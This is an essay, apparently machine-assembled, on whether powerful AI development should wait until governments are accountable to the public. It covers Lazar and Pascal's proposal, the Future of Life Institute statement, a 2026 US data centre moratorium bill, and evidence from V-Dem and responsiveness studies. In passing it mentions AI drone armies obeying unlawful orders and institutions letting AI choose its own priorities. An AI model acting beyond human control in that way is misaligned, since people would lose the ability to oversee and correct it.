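# Should Powerful AI Wait Until Democratic Institutions Are Accountable to the Public?

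## The claim, its terms and its premises

The institutions-first claim is that nobody should develop powerful AI until democratic institutions are accountable to the public. Its supporters worry about who will direct the AI and whether anyone else can hold those people accountable. They need not think that AI is bad or that it will escape human control.

Lazar and Pascal (2024) made a similar claim in *AGI and Democracy*, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) still looked some way off. They asked whether democracies should permit the pursuit of AGI at all, and their first answer was no, because a few people at very few companies were making a choice that would change everyone's life. They left room for the public to deliberately choose AGI, and they did not demand that governments reform first. But they concluded that AGI is safe for democracy only if institutions run by people can control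 it in practice, which may mean rethinking constitutional democracy itself.

The question is more urgent in late 2026 because little time seems to be left. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. He expects that another year or two of the same trend would probably bring powerful AI. The US Congress can take several years to act, so powerful AI could arrive while legislators are still debating a single bill. Waiting may therefore be possible only if it begins soon. Amodei wants compulsory testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and democracies in the lead, but he does not conclude that development should stop.

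### What counts as powerful AI

Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and could reshape the economy and the state. Writers set different thresholds. For Lazar and Pascal, AGI performs any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Amodei pictures "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a hundred million members, ten million of them working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture and so on.

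The definition has its second half because the exact score of one system matters less to the political argument than the number of copies and the work that institutions hand over to them. If a program could only prove theorems, however brilliantly, a government that used it would still have the same police, soldiers and clerks as before.

### Accountability in four parts

Officials are accountable when they must explain their decisions to the public and the public can correct, punish or remove them for those decisions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as an actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor must also be open to consequences, since otherwise it would only be supplying information.

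Bovens excludes responsiveness and public participation from accountability because they feed into a decision before it is made, while giving an account comes afterwards. Supporters of the institutions-first claim want governments to act for the public as well as report to it, so the claim needs a wider notion of accountability with four parts: authorisation, responsiveness, contestation and removal.

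Authorisation is the process by which officeholders get their power, usually an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that authorisation determines only whether they hold office legitimately and sets no standard for how well they behave afterwards. With AI, the project itself also has to be authorised, and an election fought over prices and migration gives little guidance on that.

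Responsiveness is how closely government policy follows what the public wants. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999), in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, call a government responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens signal they prefer, whether through polls, protests or votes. But the public's preferences can be inconsistent. In one of their examples, 52% of voters want more social spending and 51% want more military spending. Yet if voters must choose between raising both and raising neither, raising neither wins by 45% to 36%, with the rest indifferent. A majority also prefers raising only military spending to raising neither, and a majority prefers raising both to raising only military spending. Each option beats one of the others, so a government could pick any of the three and claim a majority for it. Nobody can therefore fairly demand that policy match the public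 will exactly, but a government still fails its public when it serves a minority through a policy that every majority would vote down.

Contestation means that people can challenge a decision while the challenge can still affect it. They can demand reasons, go to court, or get a legislature to examine the decision and block it. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, compares officials to an estate agent acting for a client. Because the business is the client's own, the client may ask for an account at any time, even if the work is impeccable. The agent must give that account in a form the client can follow. On this view, officials cannot use voters' ignorance as an excuse. This matters for AI because ministers can easily use technical detail or secrecy to avoid giving an account.

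Removal is the power to throw out those who decide. Manin and colleagues say that citizens must be able to tell whether a government serves them, and keep it or remove it accordingly. Voters judge a government's results at the end of its term. If it has used the term to make itself impossible to remove, their judgement comes too late. This is entrenchment, a change in power that the people living under it can no longer reverse.

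A regime can have some of these parts without the others. As Manin and colleagues point out, a dictator who happens to want what the people want is responsive, though nobody authorised him or can remove him. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes regimes that hold regular elections, mostly free of massive fraud, but harass the opposition and deny it media coverage. Voters there have the formal power to remove the government but no fair contest in which to use it. Holding elections is therefore not enough to satisfy the institutions-first claim.

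### Obedient AI still obeys someone

A more familiar position is that AI should wait until it is technically safe, meaning that developers can make it reliably do what its operators intend. Researchers call this alignment. Political readiness is a separate condition, and either could come first. Even a perfectly aligned AI could have operators who are not accountable to the public.

Stephen Casper, a critic of the AI safety field's focus on alignment, argues that alignment can be sufficient for safety only if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible and the technology's systemic effects cause no catastrophe. He compares AI to nuclear engineering. Reactors reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to, yet the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. Lazar and Pascal reach a similar conclusion by asking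 what "controllable" means. Somebody has to do the controlling, and decades of research on automation suggest that people who supervise a mostly automated process fail when they are needed.

Better alignment could even make the political problem worse. Amodei describes a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders, which trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to. A ruler who depends on human soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to carry out orders. The more dependably machines obey in their place, the less the ruler needs anyone's consent.

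Technical work is still necessary, because even the most accountable government could not govern well with a system that ignored its instructions. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to Casper that a good outcome needs both kinds of progress, since without alignment more and more people would become able to create powerful systems indifferent to human life. Casper answered that existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already. That leaves a lot of room for error, and Amodei, whose company builds such systems, thinks serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far off.

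### The five premises

Set out as an argument, the institutions-first claim depends on five premises.

1. Governments do not now reliably serve the public.
2. Powerful AI under such governments would do harm that is hard to reverse.
3. Reform is possible within a tolerable time.
4. Someone can enforce a wait.
5. The harm that the wait avoids exceeds the cost of the delay.

The argument succeeds only if all its premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 33%. They are not independent, however, because slower reform would also make the wait harder to enforce and more expensive.

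Amodei comes close to denying the first premise. He writes that modern democracies have largely managed to balance state power against liberty, and he sees public alarm about AI as accountability working as it should. Whether governments answer to the public is an empirical question, and alarm alone does not show that officials have acted on it.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) supports the premise about lasting harm by describing two ways a free society could fail. The state may become despotic through surveillance and control, or it may lose legitimacy and become weaker relative to private actors who have AGI. The second danger is a problem for the institutions-first claim, because a perfectly accountable government can still be too weak to restrain a company. Critics of the premise can also argue that narrower laws would prevent the worst harm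 without general reform. Amodei's list of such laws includes a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to the loophole that lets the state buy Americans' personal data in bulk.

People who say that reform is too slow reject the third premise. Those who want AI and institutions to improve together also reject it, but because they doubt that reform will succeed without AI's help. Lazar says in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* that liberal democratic institutions are sliding into mutually reinforcing crises, and that AI may bring authoritarian rule to much of the world or may be the best hope of escape. If AI is the best hope, waiting would deprive institutions of the help they need.

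The objection that rivals would not wait is about whether a wait could be enforced. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If that is roughly right, the objection also weakens the fifth premise, because if a democracy waited, a rival would inflict the harm instead. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow a technology when they choose to, but no country feared that it would lose a war without cloning.

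Another objection, that people would die because of the delay, bears directly on the fifth premise. Amodei expects AI to produce drug candidates for diseases that nobody has treated successfully, and people with those diseases would be among those harmed by waiting.

The first and fourth premises are also in tension. If governments do not reliably serve the public, it is hard to see why they would enforce a burdensome wait on the public's behalf, or reform themselves during it. A supporter of the claim has to find a body strong enough to stop development and trustworthy enough to be given that power.

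One version of the argument doesn't depend on weighing the downsides of each option. If powerful AI is the people's business, in Waldron's sense, then those who build it without the people's authority wrong them even when the results are good. This is close to Lazar and Pascal's reason for demanding a democratic decision. But it proves less than the institutions-first claim. If the public understood the choice and voted to go ahead under today's institutions, this argument would give no reason to wait. The case for still waiting for better institutions would depend on the premises about harm and the downsides of waiting.

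### The Collingridge dilemma

Both sides in this dispute can appeal to an idea that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, published in 1980. Early on, when society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this difficulty to interests that form around a technology once it is widely used and then resist any restriction. AI seems to fit the pattern, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

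Supporters of waiting stress the loss of control. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that a society has the most freedom of choice when it first introduces a technology, before investment and habit fix its early commitments in place. On this reading, a country should decide who controls powerful AI before acquiring it, because afterwards the people in control will have a say in that decision.

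Their opponents stress the lack of knowledge. Amodei gives the dilemma as a reason why Anthropic favoured transparency rules over stricter laws in 2023 and 2024. The company had learned the same lesson from its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that a fixed list of requirements for future models would very likely omit some of the biggest risks, while items of little importance would take up 95% of the compliance effort. Institutions designed for an AI that nobody has yet seen might go wrong in the same way. By 2026, however, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, so lack of knowledge no longer justifies delaying rules for at least some dangers.

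How much ignorance remains depends on the kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that societies cope fairly well when a new technology does damage in a familiar way. A government that spies on its opponents or orders its forces against citizens does damage in a very familiar way, and constitutions already contain defences against it. This favours the supporters of waiting, because they can work on courts and elections without knowing what the next model will do. But the same article finds control hardest where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, or where the risk depends on how people respond to it politically, and both are true of powerful AI.

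In the article's comparatively encouraging record, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later. That delay was tolerable only because the environment did not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. According to the institutions-first argument, a similar delay in politics would not be tolerable, because if a government can use AI to make itself impossible to remove, the public may never catch up.

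*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. According to Genus and Stirling, his remedy was to keep several options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. A wait does well by that standard if it can end as soon as it proves mistaken, but badly if a hostile state uses the time to gain a lead that nobody can close.

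## Stating what would wait, and for what

The harm from a mistaken wait depends partly on how easily someone can end it, and nobody can judge that without knowing exactly what would wait and what would end the wait. The statement "Powerful AI should wait for accountable government" doesn't yet specify either. Two people could agree with it even if one wants to stop a company from training its next model and the other wants to stop construction at a site in Texas.

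To make the claim definite, its supporters have to specify what stops, whose institutions must be ready, what standard those institutions must meet, and who ends the wait. The proposals in Lazar and Pascal's essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) make these choices differently. The *Statement* is an open letter that the institute, an AI think tank, launched in October 2025. The *Act* is a bill to halt construction of the large computing sites on which AI runs.

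### Four choices

A halt could cover training, release, new data centres or only the most powerful systems. The U.S. Senate bill quotes an open letter from March 2023 in which more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers asked every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A halt on release alone would make little sense for the institutions-first side, because companies could keep building powerful AI and using it in-house, where the public would know even less about it. A halt on new data centres would limit computing power, but developers could still train and release whatever their existing machines allow. A halt on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human, would still let people build AI that matches skilled professionals, which is already powerful enough to reshape a state.

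The choice of institutions is just as open. If only the United States has to be ready, Canadians and Kenyans will live with powerful AI because of a judgement made in America. If every country with a frontier developer has to be ready, the others will have to wait for the least accountable one.

The standard for ending the wait could be an event with a date, such as a vote or a new law. It could also be a condition, such as public support or accountable government, which somebody has to measure and which can lapse soon after the wait ends.

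Texas showed in 2026 why it matters who ends a wait. Governor Greg Abbott announced a moratorium on data centre approvals in September, then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium that would last until the legislature passed protections. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that the state's environmental regulator then resumed approving projects on a directive from Abbott's office.

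### Lazar and Pascal's green light

Public debate in 2023 was mostly about guardrails, rules that limit the harm AI does as companies develop it. Lazar and Pascal thought guardrails were necessary, but they also wanted democratic approval before anyone pursued AGI.

"Pursuit" is hard to define in law. In early 2024 anyone could see who was pursuing AGI, because the leading labs had announced it as their mission. But two companies could train identical models, one calling its model a step towards AGI and the other calling it an office assistant. A statute would need a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, which the essay does not supply.

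For Lazar and Pascal, approval would be only the first step. Some labs had invited the public to help shape their models, and the two credit them with real improvements. But they distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because a lab that accepts input still decides which questions are open. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the investment determines its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. They therefore also want a public developer that works purely in the public interest. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme to give researchers access to computing power, might lead to one, but only with ten times the commitment.

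Lazar and Pascal's last condition concerns what happens if the project succeeds. They demand that institutions run by people control the system, and that everyone expect those institutions to use their control, because democracy could otherwise end without anyone seizing power. A system better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at governing too, so schools, workplaces and government agencies would have good reason to let it write and enforce their rules. They would then let it choose its own tasks, and eventually its own priorities.

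This standard is about institutions and is much stricter than requiring a single vote. But Lazar and Pascal do not say who would judge whether a country has met it. They also do not say whether approval should come through a referendum, an election or an act of parliament. They describe citizens as governing together "at least through our representatives", so a vote in the legislature might be enough.

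### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

The signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry also signed, as did the Pope's adviser on AI, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Daron Acemoğlu, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on institutions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter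 #65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

It is not entirely clear what would stop. The preface to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's press release for the institute says "most cognitive tasks". Getting from "most" to "essentially all" could take years of development. Under either definition, a government could still acquire AI as good as its best analysts and officers, copy it a million times and use it against its opponents. Hardin even presents the signatories as wanting controllable tools for medicine, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development".

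The signatories also differ in how they read the sentence. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description includes the scientific condition but not the public one. Bengio, by contrast, wants the public to have a much stronger say. The institute released a poll alongside the statement to show that public buy-in was missing.

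The main criticism is that the statement gives no way to tell whether either condition has been met. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether those who work for the developers count. Scientists may also be unable to agree about the safety of a system nobody has built without first building something close to it. "Strong public buy-in" might mean 60% in one country's opinion poll or a majority in every country. The statement also doesn't specify who would enforce a prohibition. A supporter can fairly answer that it is not a draft law. Its preface states the modest aim of making it common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush. If the text had specified a percentage and an enforcement agency, Bannon and Rice would probably not both have signed it.

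### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The moratorium bill, by contrast, is a draft law, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York followed in the House on 24 June with H.R. 9442, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which had nine other Democrats as original cosponsors. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presents the bill as a way to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up".

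The U.S. Senate bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre from the day it became law. The ban covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The bill does not define "at scale" or "upgrading". Server racks count as part of a data centre, so a court might rule that putting new chips in an old building is an illegal upgrade, which would keep American computing power roughly where it was. Otherwise, companies could keep refitting the buildings they have. In either case, companies could still train and release models, so one with enough chips already installed could build powerful AI during the moratorium and sell it to the police.

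The moratorium would end only when Congress had enacted one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- the economic gains reach workers, through policies that prevent AI from displacing jobs and that share the companies' wealth with the American people;
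- new data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no government subsidy, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Without that clause, a company might argue in court that Congress had already met the conditions and that the moratorium had lapsed.

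Most of the items on this list are policies. Only the communities' right to refuse a data centre changes who has a say, and it applies to the buildings rather than the AI inside them. If a perfectly accountable government decided, as its voters wished, that data centres need not create union jobs, the moratorium would continue. The bill's opening findings are closer to the institutions-first claim. They quote Dario Amodei's doubt that our political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. They also quote the Statement on Superintelligence, including its demand for public buy-in, but the condition for lifting the moratorium includes neither idea.

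The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, energy and water use, and agreements with public bodies. It would let the Secretary issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. Residents could learn a lot from the reports, including what their officials had promised a developer, but they would gain no new way to remove those officials.

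An export ban extends the wait abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The required laws are so demanding that the ban would at first cover almost every country, including allies. It would also outlast the moratorium, since the termination clause applies only to construction. A dictator could meet the requirement by decree, because the test is whether a foreign government has comparable "statutes or regulations" in effect.

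### The bill's politics after the midterms

Many Democrats opposed the bill from the start. On the day of the announcement, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that a data centre moratorium "would be idiocy" because China would move faster, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. In July Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said that his party wanted data centres to pay their fair share but had never said not to build them (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). The same article reports that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would first try for federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity prices, and turn to a moratorium if he could not get them.

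Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Edwards (2026) reports in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that data centres featured in 41 ballot measures in ten states, and that voters backed some restriction or ban in all but one of them. A week after the elections, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. On 17 November, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

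These people want the same halt but would end it under different conditions. Hawley's spokesperson said it should last until Congress passes a bill of rights that guarantees "no rate increases", according to VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Cheap electricity would satisfy him, whatever the AI did and whoever controlled it. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia has proposed a moratorium for his state and would lift it one project at a time, for developers that do not raise bills, pollute or insist on secret deals. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes that plan and quotes Matt Hasan, an economist, who calls a national moratorium blunt and costly. Hasan also warns that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to halt construction, and the differences between Hawley, Warnock and Sanders support his point.

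Congress has meanwhile moved the other way. On 19 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, with Schumer in favour and Hawley one of only two Republicans against (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December and sent it to President Trump (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). The bill speeds up permits for large energy projects, and Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it a major boost to the AI boom.

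LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows no action on the moratorium bill in either chamber beyond referral to committee. The bill will die when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably introduce a similar proposal in the new Congress, but that its prospects were unclear. McGovern and Pallone will be well placed to help it. Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who now chairs Pallone's committee, remains firmly opposed. Trump wants more data centres and could veto a moratorium, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

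### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What stops | Whose institutions must be ready | What standard they must meet | Who ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazar and Pascal | The pursuit of AGI | Those of democracies in general | Explicit public approval, then meaningful control by democratic institutions run by people | The public, by a procedure left open |
| Future of Life Institute statement | The development of superintelligence | No one's | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Left open |
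| U.S. Senate bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres, and exporting hardware to countries without comparable laws | The US Congress; for exports, the receiving country's government | Laws on AI products, workers' share of the gains and data centres | Congress, by an express clause; the export ban has no end date |

None of the three makes accountable government the condition for ending the wait. Lazar and Pascal want approval and human control, the statement's signatories want buy-in and scientific agreement, and the bill's sponsors want a statute. These conditions may be easier to meet than accountable government, which is part of their appeal. The danger is that a government could meet them and remain as unaccountable as before.

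### Could a captured legislature end the wait?

A legislature controlled by the AI companies it should regulate would find it easiest to end the wait under the U.S. Senate bill. It could pass a law that creates a federal review office, staff the office with people from the industry, add weak promises about jobs and electricity, and include the sentence that terminates the moratorium. In practice, nobody outside Congress would have to agree that these laws ensured anything. Congress could also simply repeal the moratorium, since no Congress can bind the next with an ordinary statute.

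Passing the bill would be some evidence of Congress's independence, because a fully captured Congress would never have imposed the moratorium. But members change, and the companies would have a strong reason to save their money for the vote to end the moratorium.

How far this describes the real Congress is disputed. Sanders told reporters that lawmakers had failed to act on AI because of $150 million or more in contributions and outside election spending, NOTUS reports. Symons (2026), in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap*, writes that energy and technology companies spent a million dollars a day lobbying for faster permits, and that the permitting bill's four sponsors blocked every amendment, including one to keep data centres off public land. Both men are campaigning against the industry, and heavy lobbying does not amount to control. The same bill could make data centres pay about $55 billion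 towards power lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy, according to an estimate that one of its sponsors cited to Edwards. A legislature that the industry controlled would be unlikely to include that provision.

The Statement on Superintelligence would be harder for a captured legislature to get around, since no vote can make scientists agree or the public enthusiastic. The legislature's best hope would be to appoint a friendly panel and a friendly pollster, which it could do because the statement doesn't specify who judges whether its conditions are met. An independent judge would prevent that but not the deeper problem, which is that scientists might truly agree that superintelligence was controllable, and the public might truly want it for the cures it promised, while the officials who would control it answered to nobody.

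Under Lazar and Pascal's proposal, a captured legislature could give the green light itself if representatives may speak for the public. A referendum would be riskier for the legislature, but legislators would still write the question, and the companies could outspend their opponents. The requirement of meaningful control is a better defence, but only if "democratic" means accountable to the public, since a captured legislature is still elected. Control by a human institution would not be enough, because a ministry that takes its orders from a company might control AGI very tightly on the company's behalf. If accountability is required, the proposal becomes very close to the institutions-first claim, and someone would have to find out whether officials really do answer to the public.

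## Checking whether governments answer to the public now

Political scientists have two main ways to check whether governments answer to the public. Some ask experts to rate a country's institutions on how officials get their power, who can challenge them and whether voters can remove them. Others test responsiveness by comparing what the public wants with what the government does. Both methods have well-informed critics, and the answer varies a lot from country to country.

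### How V-Dem turns judgements into scores

The largest collection of expert ratings comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its staff ask researchers who know a country specific questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, rather than how democratic the country is. The researchers pick from a fixed list of answers. The answers on whether a national election was free and fair run from 0 (not at all) to 4 (yes). Five or more experts typically rate each item, according to V-Dem.

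Some experts are stricter than others, so a statistical model estimates how strictly each one rates and adjusts for it. The model gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to go up when everyone else's go down. The more the experts disagree, the wider the uncertainty range around the result.

The project then combines the results into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: the share of adults who may vote, whether officials are elected, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. V-Dem calculates both the average and the product of the components, then takes the midpoint of the two. Including the product means one bad component lowers the score more than it would in an average alone, so a government cannot fully make up for jailing journalists by giving everyone the vote. If all five counted equally in the average, a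 country with four perfect components and a fifth at 0.5 would have an average of 0.9 and a product of 0.5, for a final score of 0.7.

The Liberal Democracy Index is closer to what the institutions-first claim requires. It combines the electoral index with a second index that covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. None of this measures responsiveness, so a government could score well and still ignore what most people want.

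### The latest scores

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these scores for the end of 2025:

| Country | Liberal democracy | Electoral democracy | Checks, rule of law and civil liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Spain | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Poland | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
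| Italy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Denmark has the highest score in the world. The United States ranks 51st of 179 countries, after its score fell from 0.75 in a single year. V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score, so the fall is much larger than the uncertainty. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 followed a steeper one-year drop. The steepest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

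The United States and Italy have the same electoral score but differ in their checks on power. The American ratings that fell most include those for whether Congress investigates misconduct by the executive, whether other bodies oversee the executive, and how far the government tries to censor the media. In the terms used earlier, contestation got much weaker while authorisation and removal changed little.

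That is partly because V-Dem's experts rate a country's elections only in years when it holds them, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 elections. Nord and colleagues had worried about the 2026 midterms because the Justice Department had requested voter lists and other election records from nearly every state and sued the 24 that refused. The president's party lost both chambers of Congress in those midterms. The result shows that American voters can still remove the people who write their laws, though it does not prove that every part of the election was fair.

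The large EU countries have moved in different directions. In the yearly scores in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, France hardly moved between 2015 and 2025, Germany slipped from 0.85 to 0.78, and Italy fell from 0.79 to 0.64. Nord and colleagues now class Italy as a country in democratic decline and Poland as one that was declining until recently.

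### Are the experts too gloomy?

Some political scientists doubt that ratings like these can show whether democracy is declining. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that require little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the past decade. Ruling parties were losing about as often as they had since the late 1990s. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed for their work.

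Little and Meng suspect the experts have become stricter. News coverage of democratic decline has grown, and an expert who keeps reading about Hungary may start to see the same pattern at home. V-Dem's model adjusts for experts who are always strict, but it assumes their standards stay the same over time. If they all became stricter together, a stable country would appear to decline. Little and Meng accept that leaders may also be using subtler methods that do not appear in the factual record, but they think bias explains at least part of the difference.

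In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers reply to this criticism. They argue that plain facts can mislead too, because an elected leader who wants to stay in power now tends to weaken the courts and the press rather than stuff ballot boxes. They also tested whether V-Dem's experts had become gloomier. The experts can revise their old ratings, and those who had become gloomier should have lowered them. Fewer than 1.4% changed any of the ratings examined, and their changes had no consistent direction. General gloom should also have lowered scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 did neither. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time, V-Dem's model probably could not correct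 for it.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, then ran an experiment on 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about world democracy before one about their own country, and the rest did the reverse. If pessimism about the world affects how experts see their own country, the first group should have rated their own countries lower. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), that group averaged 0.31 and the other 0.35, a difference small enough to be chance. Thinking about world democracy first did make the experts more pessimistic about their country's restaurants, which Marquardt and colleagues take as a sign that experts are more careful about the subject they know. But one survey question is a much weaker influence than ten years of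 bad news, so the experiment cannot rule out a slow change in standards.

The argument about the world average remains unresolved. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which also relies on factual indicators, found no change or at most a modest decline. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng wrote that they wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle the question.

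This doubt applies much less to the United States. In a commentary added to the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say the report overstates some of its conclusions about global decline, since 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change in 2025. But they call the American fall "the big story".

Other organisations also report a decline in the United States, but a smaller one. Pew Research Center reports that Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered the country's score from 84 to 81 out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, which is two points on a 100-point scale. V-Dem's score fell by 18 points on the same scale. The organisations measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to put much weight on V-Dem's exact figure of 0.57.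 Freedom House also relies on experts, so a bias that experts share, such as dislike of a particular president, could affect both its rating and V-Dem's.

### Whose wishes become law

The best-known study of government responsiveness in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published in 2014. They collected 1,779 questions from national polls conducted between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated what share of people in the middle of the income scale favoured the change, and what share of people at the 90th percentile did. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

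On its own, the support of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page held the views of the rich and interest groups constant, their influence almost disappeared. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when a fifth of the rich favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

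Critics replied that the rich and the middle mostly want the same things. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* examined a slightly larger version of the data and found that support in the two groups differed by ten percentage points or less on 82% of the questions. Even when the gap was larger, the two groups tended to rank policies in a similar order. In Enns's made-up example, 72% of the middle and 60% of the rich want more money for schools, while 52% of the middle and 40% of the rich want a higher minimum wage. Both groups prefer the school funding, so a politician who listened only to the rich would still put the middle's favourite first. Enns calls this coincidental representation, and calculates that policy ends up about where it would if politicians had followed the middle and ignored the rich.

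The example also shows the limits of the argument. Most middle-income people want the higher minimum wage, but most rich people do not. A government that obeyed the rich would get the order right and still refuse the increase.

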